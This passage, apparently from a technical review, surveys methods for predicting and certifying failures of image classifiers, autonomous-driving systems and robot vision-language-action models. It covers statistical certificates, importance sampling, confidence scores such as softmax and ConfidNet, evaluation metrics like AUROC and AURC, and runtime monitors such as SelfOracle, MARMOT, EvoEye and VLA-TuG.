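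An engineer might require a distance of at least ρ whenever the confidence is at least κ. The images that violate this requirement lie in one corner of the plane, where the confidence is at least κ and the distance is below ρ. An ε-net is a sample that has at least one point in every such corner whose probability is at least ε. If a corner contains no point of the ε-net, its probability is below ε. This holds for all corners at once, so the engineer can choose ρ and κ after seeing the sample.

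A random sample of s images is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))).

Here d, the VC dimension of the set of corners, is 2. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula because the corners depend only on confidence and distance. With ε = 0.01% and δ = 0.5%, the formula gives a sample size of 989,534 images. Testing a single corner chosen in advance would take about 53,000, so choosing the corner later takes almost 19 times as many images.

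However, images from anywhere in the input space can land in the same corner. The certificate bounds how common the fragile images are, but it doesn't show what they share, where to find them, or whether the confident answers are correct. The same argument works for other pairs of numbers. For example, an engineer could record a monitor's failure score and the simulator's safety margin, and bound the share of runs where both are low.

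Blohm and colleagues bound the share of fragile images among the confident ones by dividing ε by a lower limit on the share of confident images. With a limit of 1%, the bound is 1%. This result depends on how well they measure the distances. A program that attacks the classifier may miss the nearest image with a different answer and so overstate the distance. A verification program gives a safe lower limit on the distance but takes much longer on large networks.

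Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. In 211 of 230 trials, results on new images were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 make up 8% of the trials, while the guarantee permits an error probability of 1%. They attribute most of these 19 to particular splits of the data. The samples were also not independent. For CIFAR-10, they made nearly a million images by adding random noise to about 10,000 photographs.

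The theorem for changed data shows that even a small difference between the sampled and the real distribution greatly weakens the certificate. A total variation distance of 0.1% raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a distance of 0.5% raises it above 100%.

### Estimating the failure rate from an imperfect map

A failure map can also help an engineer estimate how often a system fails in normal use, even if the map is partly wrong. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) learn a failure region with a Gaussian process and then sample from it more often than it would come up in normal use.

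Let q(x) be the probability density of inputs in normal use, and let s(x) be a density concentrated on the learned region. The engineer draws her samples from a mixture of the two,

r(x) = a s(x) + (1 − a) q(x),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. She counts each success as 0 and each failure as the importance weight q(x)/r(x). If F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the expected value of a count is

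∫ F(x) [q(x)/r(x)] r(x) dx = ∫ F(x) q(x) dx,

which is the failure rate in normal use. The density r cancels out, so errors in the map don't bias the estimate. The mixture only has to reach every kind of failure that occurs in normal use, and the share 1 − a drawn from q ensures this. It also limits every weight to 1/(1 − a). The engineer has to fix the map before she draws these samples.

Errors in the map make the estimate less precise. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of inputs and the mapped region contains 0.2% of inputs. The engineer draws half of her samples from the region, in proportion to normal use, and half from all inputs. To correct for oversampling the region, she gives each failure inside it a weight of about 0.004 and each failure outside it a weight of 2. If the region contains every failure, she needs about 330 times fewer samples than with ordinary random testing. If it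 contains 90% of them, she needs only about five times fewer, because the missed failures cause nearly all the variance.

The estimate becomes unstable if she leaves out the samples from normal use and the remaining distribution rarely produces the missed failures. Suppose it produces them 10,000 times less often than normal use does, so each one gets a weight of 10,000. A million samples will then have a 99% chance of including none. In that case the estimate is close to 0.09% and looks reliable, because the observed variance is small. If one does appear, it adds a percentage point to the estimate, which is ten times the true failure rate.

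With bounded weights, Dietrich and colleagues can prove an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with probability at least 1 − β:

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − a)),

where Z is the average of the N counts and V is their observed variance. They argue that, with an ideal map, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary random testing. For any fixed a below 1, however, the variance stays above zero even with a perfect map, so the faster rate eventually gives way to the slower one.

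In a simulated test of adaptive cruise control, where the system failed from 0.845% of starting conditions, the margin shrank at close to the faster rate. A second test used a four-rotor drone whose starting state had 12 variables. With a million samples, the method gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary random testing, and the true rate was about 1.37%. The reported 1.38% is slightly lower than expected, because the formula adds about 0.02 percentage points to the estimate even with a perfect map, which would give a limit of about 1.39%. The learned region missed some failures in this test. It had only two dimensions, because the requirement concerned only the drone's height.

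### From the simulator to the real system

The cruise-control test also shows what can happen when a model is wrong. Dietrich and colleagues started with conditions from which a car could stop safely if it braked at 8 metres per second squared. When they reduced the braking to 3, some of these conditions led to a crash. If the simulated braking is wrong, more simulations only make the engineer more confident in a wrong map. She still needs to test the real car from conditions marked as safe to find out how many of those conditions lead to failure on the road.

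A map also covers only the inputs that the engineer varies and the simulator can produce. In the F-16 test, the initial roll ranged from 36 to 51 degrees, so the map doesn't cover an aircraft that starts level. If she maps a pedestrian classifier's failures by varying only the sun's height and the pedestrian's distance, she can't discover that it also fails when the lens is dirty.

Varying more conditions soon makes the map too expensive. *Part-X* used at most three inputs and leaves higher dimensions to future work.

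## Failure predictors for image classifiers

A photograph has too many pixels for researchers to map a classifier's failure region as they would in a simulator with three settings. Instead, they give each image a score and use labelled test images to measure how well the scores separate errors from correct answers. The classifier's own confidence is already one such score, so a trained failure predictor is useful only if it separates them better.

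### The model's own confidence

For each class k, an image classifier computes a number z_k. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), with the sum running over all classes j.

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The softmax baseline uses this probability as the model's confidence and raises an alarm when it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as the standard for later methods to improve on.

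| Data | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, similar images in 100 classes | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

The probabilities can be misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the digit classifier random noise, its average confidence was 91%. But AUROC depends only on how the predictions rank by confidence, and wrong answers usually had lower confidence than correct ones.

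### Predicting the probability of the true class

Suppose an image shows a cyclist, but a classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6 and "cyclist" 0.4. Its confidence is 0.6, the same as if the answer were right, while the probability of the true class is only 0.4. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed the true-class probability as a better score than confidence. If it exceeds 1/2, the answer must be correct, and if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong. In between, either is possible.

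Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to predict its probability:

1. Train the base model as usual and freeze it.
2. Feed the features from its second-to-last layer into a small network of five layers that returns a number between 0 and 1.
3. Train this network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the probability that the base model gave to the true class.
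4. Copy the layers of the base model that compute the features, and fine-tune the copy together with the small network. The original still provides the answers.

ConfidNet beat softmax on every dataset tested. The table also shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the alarm precision averaged over all shares of failures caught.

| Data | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision area, softmax | Precision area, ConfidNet |
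|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.971 | 0.978 | 38% | 57% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.932 | 0.934 | 48% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 45% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 72% | 74% |
| CamVid, road scenes | 0.844 | 0.850 | 49% | 51% |

The gains are small, except in precision on MNIST. The follow-up paper *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that a deeper network doesn't help.

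One reason is that the true-class probability separates errors so well only because it uses the correct answer. ConfidNet can at best learn the average of this probability over images that look alike. Suppose a two-class model gives its answer a probability of m, and its probabilities are correct for every image. The true class then has probability m in a share m of cases and 1 − m in the rest, which averages m² + (1 − m)². This average rises with m, so even a perfectly trained ConfidNet would rank the images as softmax does. It can improve the ranking only where the base model's probabilities are wrong, as Gollakota and colleagues' results on loss prediction would suggest.

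### Why the predictor sees few errors

ConfidNet learns from the images that the base model was trained on. Large networks fit these almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to learn from, and those errors may differ from the ones on new images. On CIFAR-100, the base model was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones.

Corbière and colleagues therefore tried training ConfidNet on a tenth of the images, held out from the base model's training. On CIFAR-100, the base model made roughly 1,700 errors on the 5,000 held-out images, compared with 2,000 on the other 45,000, and ConfidNet's precision area hardly changed. On MNIST, the base model was more than 97% accurate, so the 6,000 held-out images contained fewer than 180 errors. ConfidNet's precision area fell from 57% to 33%, below softmax's 38%. Holding out more images would provide more errors but leave fewer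 images for training the base model.

When errors are scarce, a failure predictor learns more from the true-class probability than from a yes-or-no failure label. A correct answer with a true-class probability of 0.55 is almost a failure, so the predictor can learn from successes too, just as an engineer can learn from the safety margins of successful simulator runs. On CIFAR-10, the precision area was 49.9% with the true-class probability and 48.0% with yes-or-no labels.

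### Two benchmarks that favoured softmax

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from four research fields that had rarely tested against one another. They used six image datasets and several sources of failure:

- new images from the same distribution as the training data
- new variants of known classes, or images from new places such as another hospital
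- 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths
- objects from classes that the model had never seen

The measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the error rate on accepted images averaged over all acceptance rates. A lower AURC is better. The table gives selected results for convolutional networks. The dropout column uses softmax probabilities averaged over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off.

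| Test images | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Tissue samples | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.0% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9% | 26.9% | 29.0% |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat softmax across realistic failure sources. Excluding unseen classes, ConfidNet did beat plain softmax in five of twelve comparisons, but on the animal photographs its average error rate was more than twice softmax's. An engineer with a new dataset couldn't have known in advance which result to expect.

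Dropout, which needs 50 runs per image, improved on plain softmax in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But on tissue from a new hospital, it raised the average error rate of the other type of base model, a vision transformer, from 6.3% to 30.4%.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax look worse than it is. Computers usually store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round anything above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1. A very confident model therefore gives many images the same score, so they can't be ranked against each other. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95, a far larger gain than any of ConfidNet's in the original experiments.

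Results on medical images were similar. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and breast ultrasound scans. Where possible, they kept the network design and the use of dropout in training the same for every score, and they repeated the training five times. No score consistently beat softmax. The result was the same when they repeated the comparison with two other network designs, leaving out ConfidNet and two other methods that took a lot of compute to train.

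All the AUROCs were above 0.75, so the scores detected some errors. But at a false-alarm rate of 20%, the miss rate was very high on most datasets. The evidence is also weaker for some datasets, such as the ultrasound one, which had only about 156 test scans. The base model was wrong on about 40 of them, too few to detect small differences between scores.

### Unfamiliar images and likely errors

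Many researchers have worked on a related problem, detecting images unlike anything in the training data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that such detectors are often worse than softmax at predicting errors on familiar images. They compared four detectors that leave the base model's answers unchanged, so all the scores in this table had to find the same errors on CIFAR-100:

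| Score | AUROC for errors on familiar images |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.849 |
| MLogit | 0.777 |
| Energy | 0.768 |
| ReAct | 0.749 |
| ODIN | 0.690 |

Zhu and colleagues explain this by comparing the best possible rejection rules for the two tasks. Suppose an error costs 1 and rejecting an image costs c. To limit the cost of errors, a system should accept an image x only if

max P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c, with the maximum taken over all classes y.

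To separate familiar from unfamiliar images, it should accept x only if

p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π)/π,

where π is the share of familiar images. The rule for errors depends on how ambiguous the image is, while the rule for unfamiliar images depends on how common such images are in each group.

In Sammut's example of two classes centred at −1 and 1, any answer at x = 0 is wrong half the time. At x = 4, the class centred at 1 has a probability of 99.97%, so the model is almost never wrong, but such inputs are more than 100 times rarer than those near 0. If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, a detector of unfamiliar inputs therefore rejects x = 4 before x = 0.

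A system that encounters both kinds of failure may therefore need two scores. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 also received images of new objects from CIFAR-10. A detector that measures the distance to known classes had an average error rate of 21.9% on this mix, compared with 23.8% for softmax. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, softmax did better, with 1.4% compared with 2.1% for the distance-based detector.

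#### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues also propose improving the softmax ranking by training the base model to reach a flat minimum, a set of weights at which small changes hardly increase the loss. They reason that if small changes to the weights rarely turn a correct answer into a wrong one, correct answers must score well above the alternatives. They also noticed that late in training, AUROC can fall while accuracy is still rising.

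The method combines two existing techniques. At each training step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Later in training, it also averages the weights from different points.

With one network design, the method raised the softmax AUROC from 0.901 to 0.941 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.849 to 0.874 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 73.3% to 75.6%. These gains are larger than ConfidNet's, but they require retraining the base model. The theoretical support is also limited, because the PAC-Bayes bound that Zhu and colleagues cite concerns the error rate and doesn't imply that confidence will rank the remaining errors better.

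### How far a score is from a perfect ranking

A low AURC may be due to an accurate base model or a good score. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot separate the two by asking how well the same model would do if a perfect score put every correct answer ahead of every error. If the model's accuracy is a and it accepts a share c of images, its accuracy on accepted images would be

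1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

For a model with 90% accuracy, this gives:

| Acceptance rate | Best possible accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|
| 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 95% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 90% |

The selective-classification gap is this bound minus the actual accuracy on the accepted inputs. In the earlier table of invented counts, the base model also had 90% accuracy, and it was wrong on 2.4% of the accepted inputs when 83% were accepted. The bound at that acceptance rate is 100%, so the gap is 2.4 percentage points.

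Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five causes:

- Label noise: the image doesn't determine the right answer.
- Model capacity: a better model could have answered correctly.
- Ranking error: the score puts some likely errors ahead of answers that are more likely to be right.
- Sampling error: a finite test set gives only an estimate, with an error of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) for n images.
- Shift and imperfect training: the new images differ from the old ones, or training stopped short of the best weights.

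They state that the gap is at most the sum of these terms, but their formula for the capacity term is wrong. Suppose each image has a 10% probability that its correct label is 1, and the model always predicts 1. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the upper bound on accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 10%, so the gap is 90 points. Their terms for noise, capacity and ranking add up to 10 points. If the capacity term instead measured the distance to the best classifier, which is right 90% of the time, the sum would be 90 points. But the corrected noise and capacity terms always add up to the error rate on accepted images, which the gap can't exceed anyway. An engineer therefore can't use the sum to work out how much each cause contributes.

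The gap between the upper bound on accuracy and the actual accuracy can be split exactly into only two parts. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy has an error probability of 2% on half of the images and 18% on the other half. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the bound is 100%, but someone who knew these probabilities could reach only 98%, by accepting the easier half. If a fifth of the images that the score accepts come from the harder half, the actual accuracy is 94.8%. Of the 5.2-point gap, 3.2 points are ranking error, and the other 2 remain even when the probabilities are known. A better score for the same model can remove only the 3.2 points, unless it uses information that separates the images further.

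#### Why recalibration barely helps

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence to match how often the model is right. An adjustment that preserves the order of the confidence scores can't change the gap.

Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, divides every z_k by a constant T before applying softmax. With more than two classes, this can change how images rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which the z_k are −2, −3 and −3 for one image and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. At T = 1, the first image has the higher confidence (0.576 against 0.512), but at T = 3 the second does (0.428 against 0.411).

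Such swaps had little effect in practice. When Zhu and colleagues chose the best T on the test data itself, AUROC rose by at most 0.0024. When they chose T on separate data, as an engineer would have to, AUROC fell slightly. Calibration during training can lower AUROC more. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class a probability below 1, lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.814.

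#### The experiments

Rabanser and Papernot varied one cause of the gap at a time. Larger networks had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 car models. The gap was larger on images whose labels human annotators disagreed about. It also grew as image corruption became stronger, and when a tumour detector was tested on tissue from another hospital.

They then compared four scores on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, reduced the gap slightly. An ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced it most. Bernhardt and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from ensembles of three networks on medical images, so this result may depend on the data.

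Another of their experiments comes closest to directly testing a trained failure predictor. They held out 20% of the training images and used them to train a small network to predict the base model's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, the network did almost no better than the model's own confidence as the base model's training went on. On CIFAR-100 and the car photographs, the network improved considerably on plain softmax but not on the ensemble.

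Trained failure predictors may therefore still be useful where the base model makes many errors. However, Rabanser and Papernot measured the advantage in squared error, which a predictor can also reduce by correcting overconfidence without changing the ranking. They report only how the advantage changed after the first round of training, not its total size.

### How the metric changes the winner

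AUROC can rise when a method makes the base model worse. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 images and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.85. A new training method adds 100 errors, all with the lowest confidence, and ranks the other images as well as before. The AUROC rises to about 0.925, the average of 0.85 and 1, although the model makes twice as many errors.

Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because it also counts the accuracy of the base model. In their benchmark on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than softmax with dropout, but dropout made the base model more accurate and so had the lower, and therefore better, AURC. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC because a lower AURC may come entirely from a more accurate base model. AURC is the better guide for an engineer choosing a complete system, but an engineer who can't change the base model only needs to compare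 how well the scores predict its failures.

A corrected version, E-AURC, subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would leave, which is 1 − a + a ln a. For a model with 90% accuracy, this is 0.52%. The remainder is the selective-classification gap averaged over all acceptance rates. The correction can reverse a comparison, as it did when Zhu and colleagues tested mixup, a method that trains on blends of two images:

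| Training on CIFAR-100 | AURC | E-AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91% | 4.97% | 0.849 |
| Mixup | 8.74% | 5.34% | 0.846 |

Mixup wins on AURC because it made the model about 2 points more accurate, but its confidence ranks the errors slightly worse.

AURC also gives great weight to a few confident errors. If the most confident of 1,000 answers is wrong, that error adds about 0.75 percentage points to the area, more than the total AURC of a perfectly ranked model with 100 errors (0.52%). An error in the middle of the ranking adds about 0.07 points. Rabanser and Papernot mention a newer measure, AUGRC, that reduces this imbalance by counting errors as a share of all images instead of accepted ones. The most confident error then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For a fixed base model, AUGRC ranks scores in the same order as AUROC.

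### From a ranking to an error rate

All these measures average over thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. Jaeger and colleagues note that researchers often neglect the choice of threshold. In the earlier example, the normally distributed scores had an AUROC of 0.92, about as good as softmax on CIFAR-10, but catching 95% of failures meant raising false alarms on 36% of successes.

A benchmark result also can't show how well a threshold will work on new data. If a new camera lowers every image's failure score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the monitor misses more failures at the old threshold. An engineer can certify the miss rate again only with independent failures from the new camera.

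## Monitors for vehicles and robots

A monitor on a car or a robot has to raise the alarm early enough for the machine or a person to react. Some engineers train monitors only on normal operation, so that anything unfamiliar triggers an alarm. Others also collect failures and train the monitor to recognise what precedes them. Training only on normal operation requires no crashes, but the monitor then learns to detect unusual situations, which may not be the dangerous ones.

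### Alarms for unfamiliar images

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, present SelfOracle, a monitor for cars that steer by camera. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. A network that has seen only normal driving reconstructs normal images well but does worse on a road in heavy rain. The method works as follows:

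1. Train the autoencoder on images from normal laps.
2. Compute the reconstruction error of each image, which is the average squared difference between its pixels and those of the reconstruction.
3. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to these errors. Set the threshold at the value that the fitted curve exceeds with probability ε.
4. During driving, average the error over the last few frames and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

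In one example, the fitted curve has a mean of about 0.038. For an ε of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065.

Stocco and Calzana tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with three driving networks on three tracks. Each network drove two laps per track in normal conditions and in seven altered ones, such as fog or rain at night, which made 72 simulations. A failure meant hitting something or leaving the road. To count as correct, an alarm had to fall within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The best autoencoder at the looser threshold gave these results:

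| ε | Failures predicted | False-alarm rate, normal conditions | False-alarm rate, altered conditions | Alarm precision, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1%, but neither threshold achieved both. The rates are per window of about three seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 4.6% means roughly one false alarm per minute of ordinary driving.

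The fitted curve worked well for this autoencoder but not for all the networks that Stocco and Calzana tried. One network, which predicted each frame from the preceding ones, ranked dangerous windows about as well as the best autoencoder (AUROC 0.915 versus 0.924). But at an ε of 5% it raised no false alarms in normal conditions and caught only 10% of failures, so its threshold was far too high. A conformal threshold would not have needed an assumption about the curve's shape, because it uses the ranks of held-out errors.

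The early warnings are also less impressive than they seem. Stocco and Calzana report that predictions remained useful about six seconds before a failure, but they advise caution. The simulator changed the weather gradually and kept it unusual for most of each drive, so an alarm six seconds before a crash may have been a response to rain that had been falling for a minute rather than to any sign of the crash itself.

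### Unusual conditions that cause no failure

The results for altered conditions show that an unusual image isn't necessarily dangerous. The false-alarm rate, which counts only windows with no failure ahead, more than doubled in rain, snow, fog and darkness. The autoencoder correctly flagged these images as unfamiliar, but the car could still handle them. Training the monitor on more normal laps wouldn't help it distinguish the kinds of rain the car can handle from those it can't, just as a hallucination detector trained only on correct statements can't distinguish false statements from true ones that are merely new.

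The opposite error occurs when the driving network is faulty. A network trained on mislabelled data, for example, may steer off the road on a clear day. An autoencoder that checks only the image is unlikely to raise an alarm, because the image resembles the ones it was trained on.

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tests the driving network's behaviour instead. The monitor alters each camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, then runs the network again on the altered image. For example, if the network steers 10 degrees to the left, it should steer 10 degrees to the right on the mirror image. If it steers only 4 degrees to the right, the uncertainty score is the difference, 6. Four other tests darken the image, increase its contrast, blur it or add noise, none of which should change the steering much.

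On a small physical vehicle, the monitor detected up to 65% of external anomalies, such as fog, and all the internal ones, such as a network trained on mislabelled images. On recordings from a simulator, it detected up to 54% of external anomalies and 88% of internal ones. It needs only one extra run of the network per image, which suits a car with limited computing power.

Ayerdi and colleagues recorded drives in which an anomaly made the vehicle leave the track, and others in which the vehicle drove correctly despite an anomaly. An alarm on the second kind of drive would be right for an anomaly detector but false for a failure predictor. Engineers therefore need such drives to determine which of the two a monitor is. A test that compares only clear-weather driving with crashes in fog can't distinguish them.

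Consistent steering doesn't prove that the car is safe either. A network that always steers straight ahead would pass all five tests but drive off the road at a bend. The monitor can also raise a false alarm when the network handles the real image correctly but makes a mistake on the altered copy.

### Learning from simulated collisions

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor on collisions. They connected Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system, to the simulator CARLA. Apollo processed simulated sensor data, so the tests included its perception errors. Many earlier studies instead gave the driving system the true positions of all vehicles.

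The monitor reads messages from Apollo's modules, which contain the detected obstacles, their predicted movements, the planned path and the commands sent to the car. It uses the last five frames, which cover a quarter of a second, to estimate the risk of a collision within the next three seconds.

Cheng and colleagues compared it with an autoencoder that receives the same messages but learns only from collision-free frames. The comparison of the two approaches is fairly direct, though the networks also differ in design. They tested both on a highway where other cars cut in and braked, and at an intersection without protected turns. They set the thresholds to target a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame. The last column is calculated from the reported alarm precision.

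| Scenario and monitor | Dangerous frames caught | Collisions with an alarm | Safe drives with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on collisions | 49% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway, autoencoder | 11% | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Intersection, trained on collisions | 65% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Intersection, autoencoder | 23% | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 |

Training on collisions clearly helped the monitor pick out dangerous frames, but the monitor still raised an alarm in most safe drives. The average highway drive had more than 400 frames, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame allows about 20 false alarms per drive. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the target rate to 1% per frame, the monitor still raised an alarm in 30 of the 50 safe highway drives and missed four of the 25 collisions. An engineer who wants few interrupted drives has to calibrate on whole drives rather than on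 single frames.

The thresholds carry no guarantee either. Cheng and colleagues chose them using validation data with only 25 highway drives. The published figures imply that the false-alarm rate on the highway test drives was about 7% instead of 5%.

In half of the highway collisions, the monitor's first alarm came at least 4.2 seconds in advance. The monitor was trained to predict collisions up to three seconds ahead, so these alarms came on frames labeled as safe. Since 84% of safe drives also had an alarm, some of the early warnings were probably coincidences. At the intersection, the median warning came 2.8 seconds in advance, compared with 1.1 seconds for a simple rule based on the time to collision. That rule also raised an alarm in every intersection drive, safe or not.

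#### Choosing new scenarios to simulate

The monitor learned from only 36 highway collisions and 137 at the intersection. To find more useful examples, Cheng and colleagues used its own errors to choose new simulations:

1. Compute the monitor's average error on every scenario simulated so far.
2. Pick one of these scenarios at random. If the errors around it are large or vary widely, simulate a similar scenario. Otherwise, draw a new one from the whole range of settings.
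3. After 20 new scenarios, retrain the monitor, recompute all the errors and repeat.

After six hours of this search, the monitor caught 56% of dangerous frames on the highway and 75% at the intersection. After six hours of random scenarios instead, it caught 43% and 69.5%, so the extra random data didn't help on the highway. Of the frames that the original monitor had missed, the new monitor caught 31% on the highway and 48% at the intersection after the targeted search, compared with 13.5% and 39% after random scenarios.

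The same search barely changed the autoencoder's results. This makes sense because an autoencoder trained only on collision-free frames can't learn from the collisions the search finds.

Cheng and colleagues tested all versions on randomly drawn scenarios, so the biased search didn't distort the comparison. But a third of the highway test drives and three-quarters of those at the intersection ended in a collision. On real roads, where collisions are far rarer, alarm precision would be much lower at the same error rates.

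### Labels from before the failure

Robots that handle objects provide more failures to learn from, because they fail often and usually do little damage. Many now use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a monitor for such models. VLA-TuG is a probe, a small network that reads the larger model's internal activations.

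At each step, the probe takes activations from one layer of the robot's model and averages them separately for the two cameras and the instruction. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, turns the resulting 6,144 numbers into a failure score and a predicted failure type. This takes about 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 54 milliseconds for the robot's model.

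The main innovation is in the labels. Suppose a robot knocks over a cup after 10 seconds and keeps moving until the attempt ends at 25 seconds. SAFE, an earlier monitor of the same kind, labels all 25 seconds as failure. It can reach a low training loss by recognising that a cup has fallen over, which is too late to prevent the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues label only the first 10 seconds as failure and leave out the rest, so the probe has to find signs that precede the mistake.

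Timely detection is the share of failures for which the alarm comes no later than the failure's onset, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A random score that stays the same throughout an attempt would get 20% on average. The table compares VLA-TuG with SAFE and with a simpler score, which measures whether the activations are closer to those of past failures or past successes.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE | Distance to past attempts |
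|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tasks seen in training | 68% | 63% | 71% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| Simulation, new combinations of familiar elements | 47% | 41% | 22% |
| Simulation, new skills | 39% | 30% | 16% |
| Real robot, new tasks | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The distance score did best on familiar tasks but was worse than chance on new skills. VLA-TuG's performance declined less as the tasks became less familiar, though its early detections also fell considerably. On the real robot, VLA-TuG was only slightly better than chance.

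In the simulated tests with many tasks, using other labels lowered VLA-TuG's score by 24% to 50% on average. On new skills, labelling whole failed attempts as failures, as SAFE does, lowered the score from 39% to 22%.

These results depend on knowing when each failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to identify the onset and type of each failure from video, for about one cent per failure. The same model labelled the training and test data, so a systematic error would affect both. To check the effect of timing errors, they moved every onset later by up to two seconds. The ranking of the methods stayed the same in the simulated tests with many tasks, but on the real robot, a one-second shift put SAFE ahead.

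### Limiting false alarms and late alarms together

Podolinsky and colleagues chose the alarm threshold with the *Learn then Test* method of Angelopoulos and colleagues. They required the false-alarm rate to stay below one limit and the share of early detections to stay above another, with 90% confidence. If the calibration data can't show that any threshold meets both limits, the method returns none.

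They repeated the calibration for 14 divisions of the simulated tasks into seen and unseen ones. For each false-alarm limit, they report the strictest early-detection requirement that at least half of the calibrations could certify. The table's last column shows a conformal threshold on the same probe.

| Limit on false alarms | Required early detections | Calibrations certified | False-alarm limit met on new tasks | Early-detection requirement met on new tasks | False-alarm limit met on new tasks, conformal |
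|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 |

On new attempts at familiar tasks, every certified threshold met both limits. On new tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply, 40% to 86% of the certified thresholds met the false-alarm limit. The paper's summary puts earlier methods at 21% or less. That is correct for the conformal threshold in the table, but another conformal method that varies its threshold over time reached 29%.

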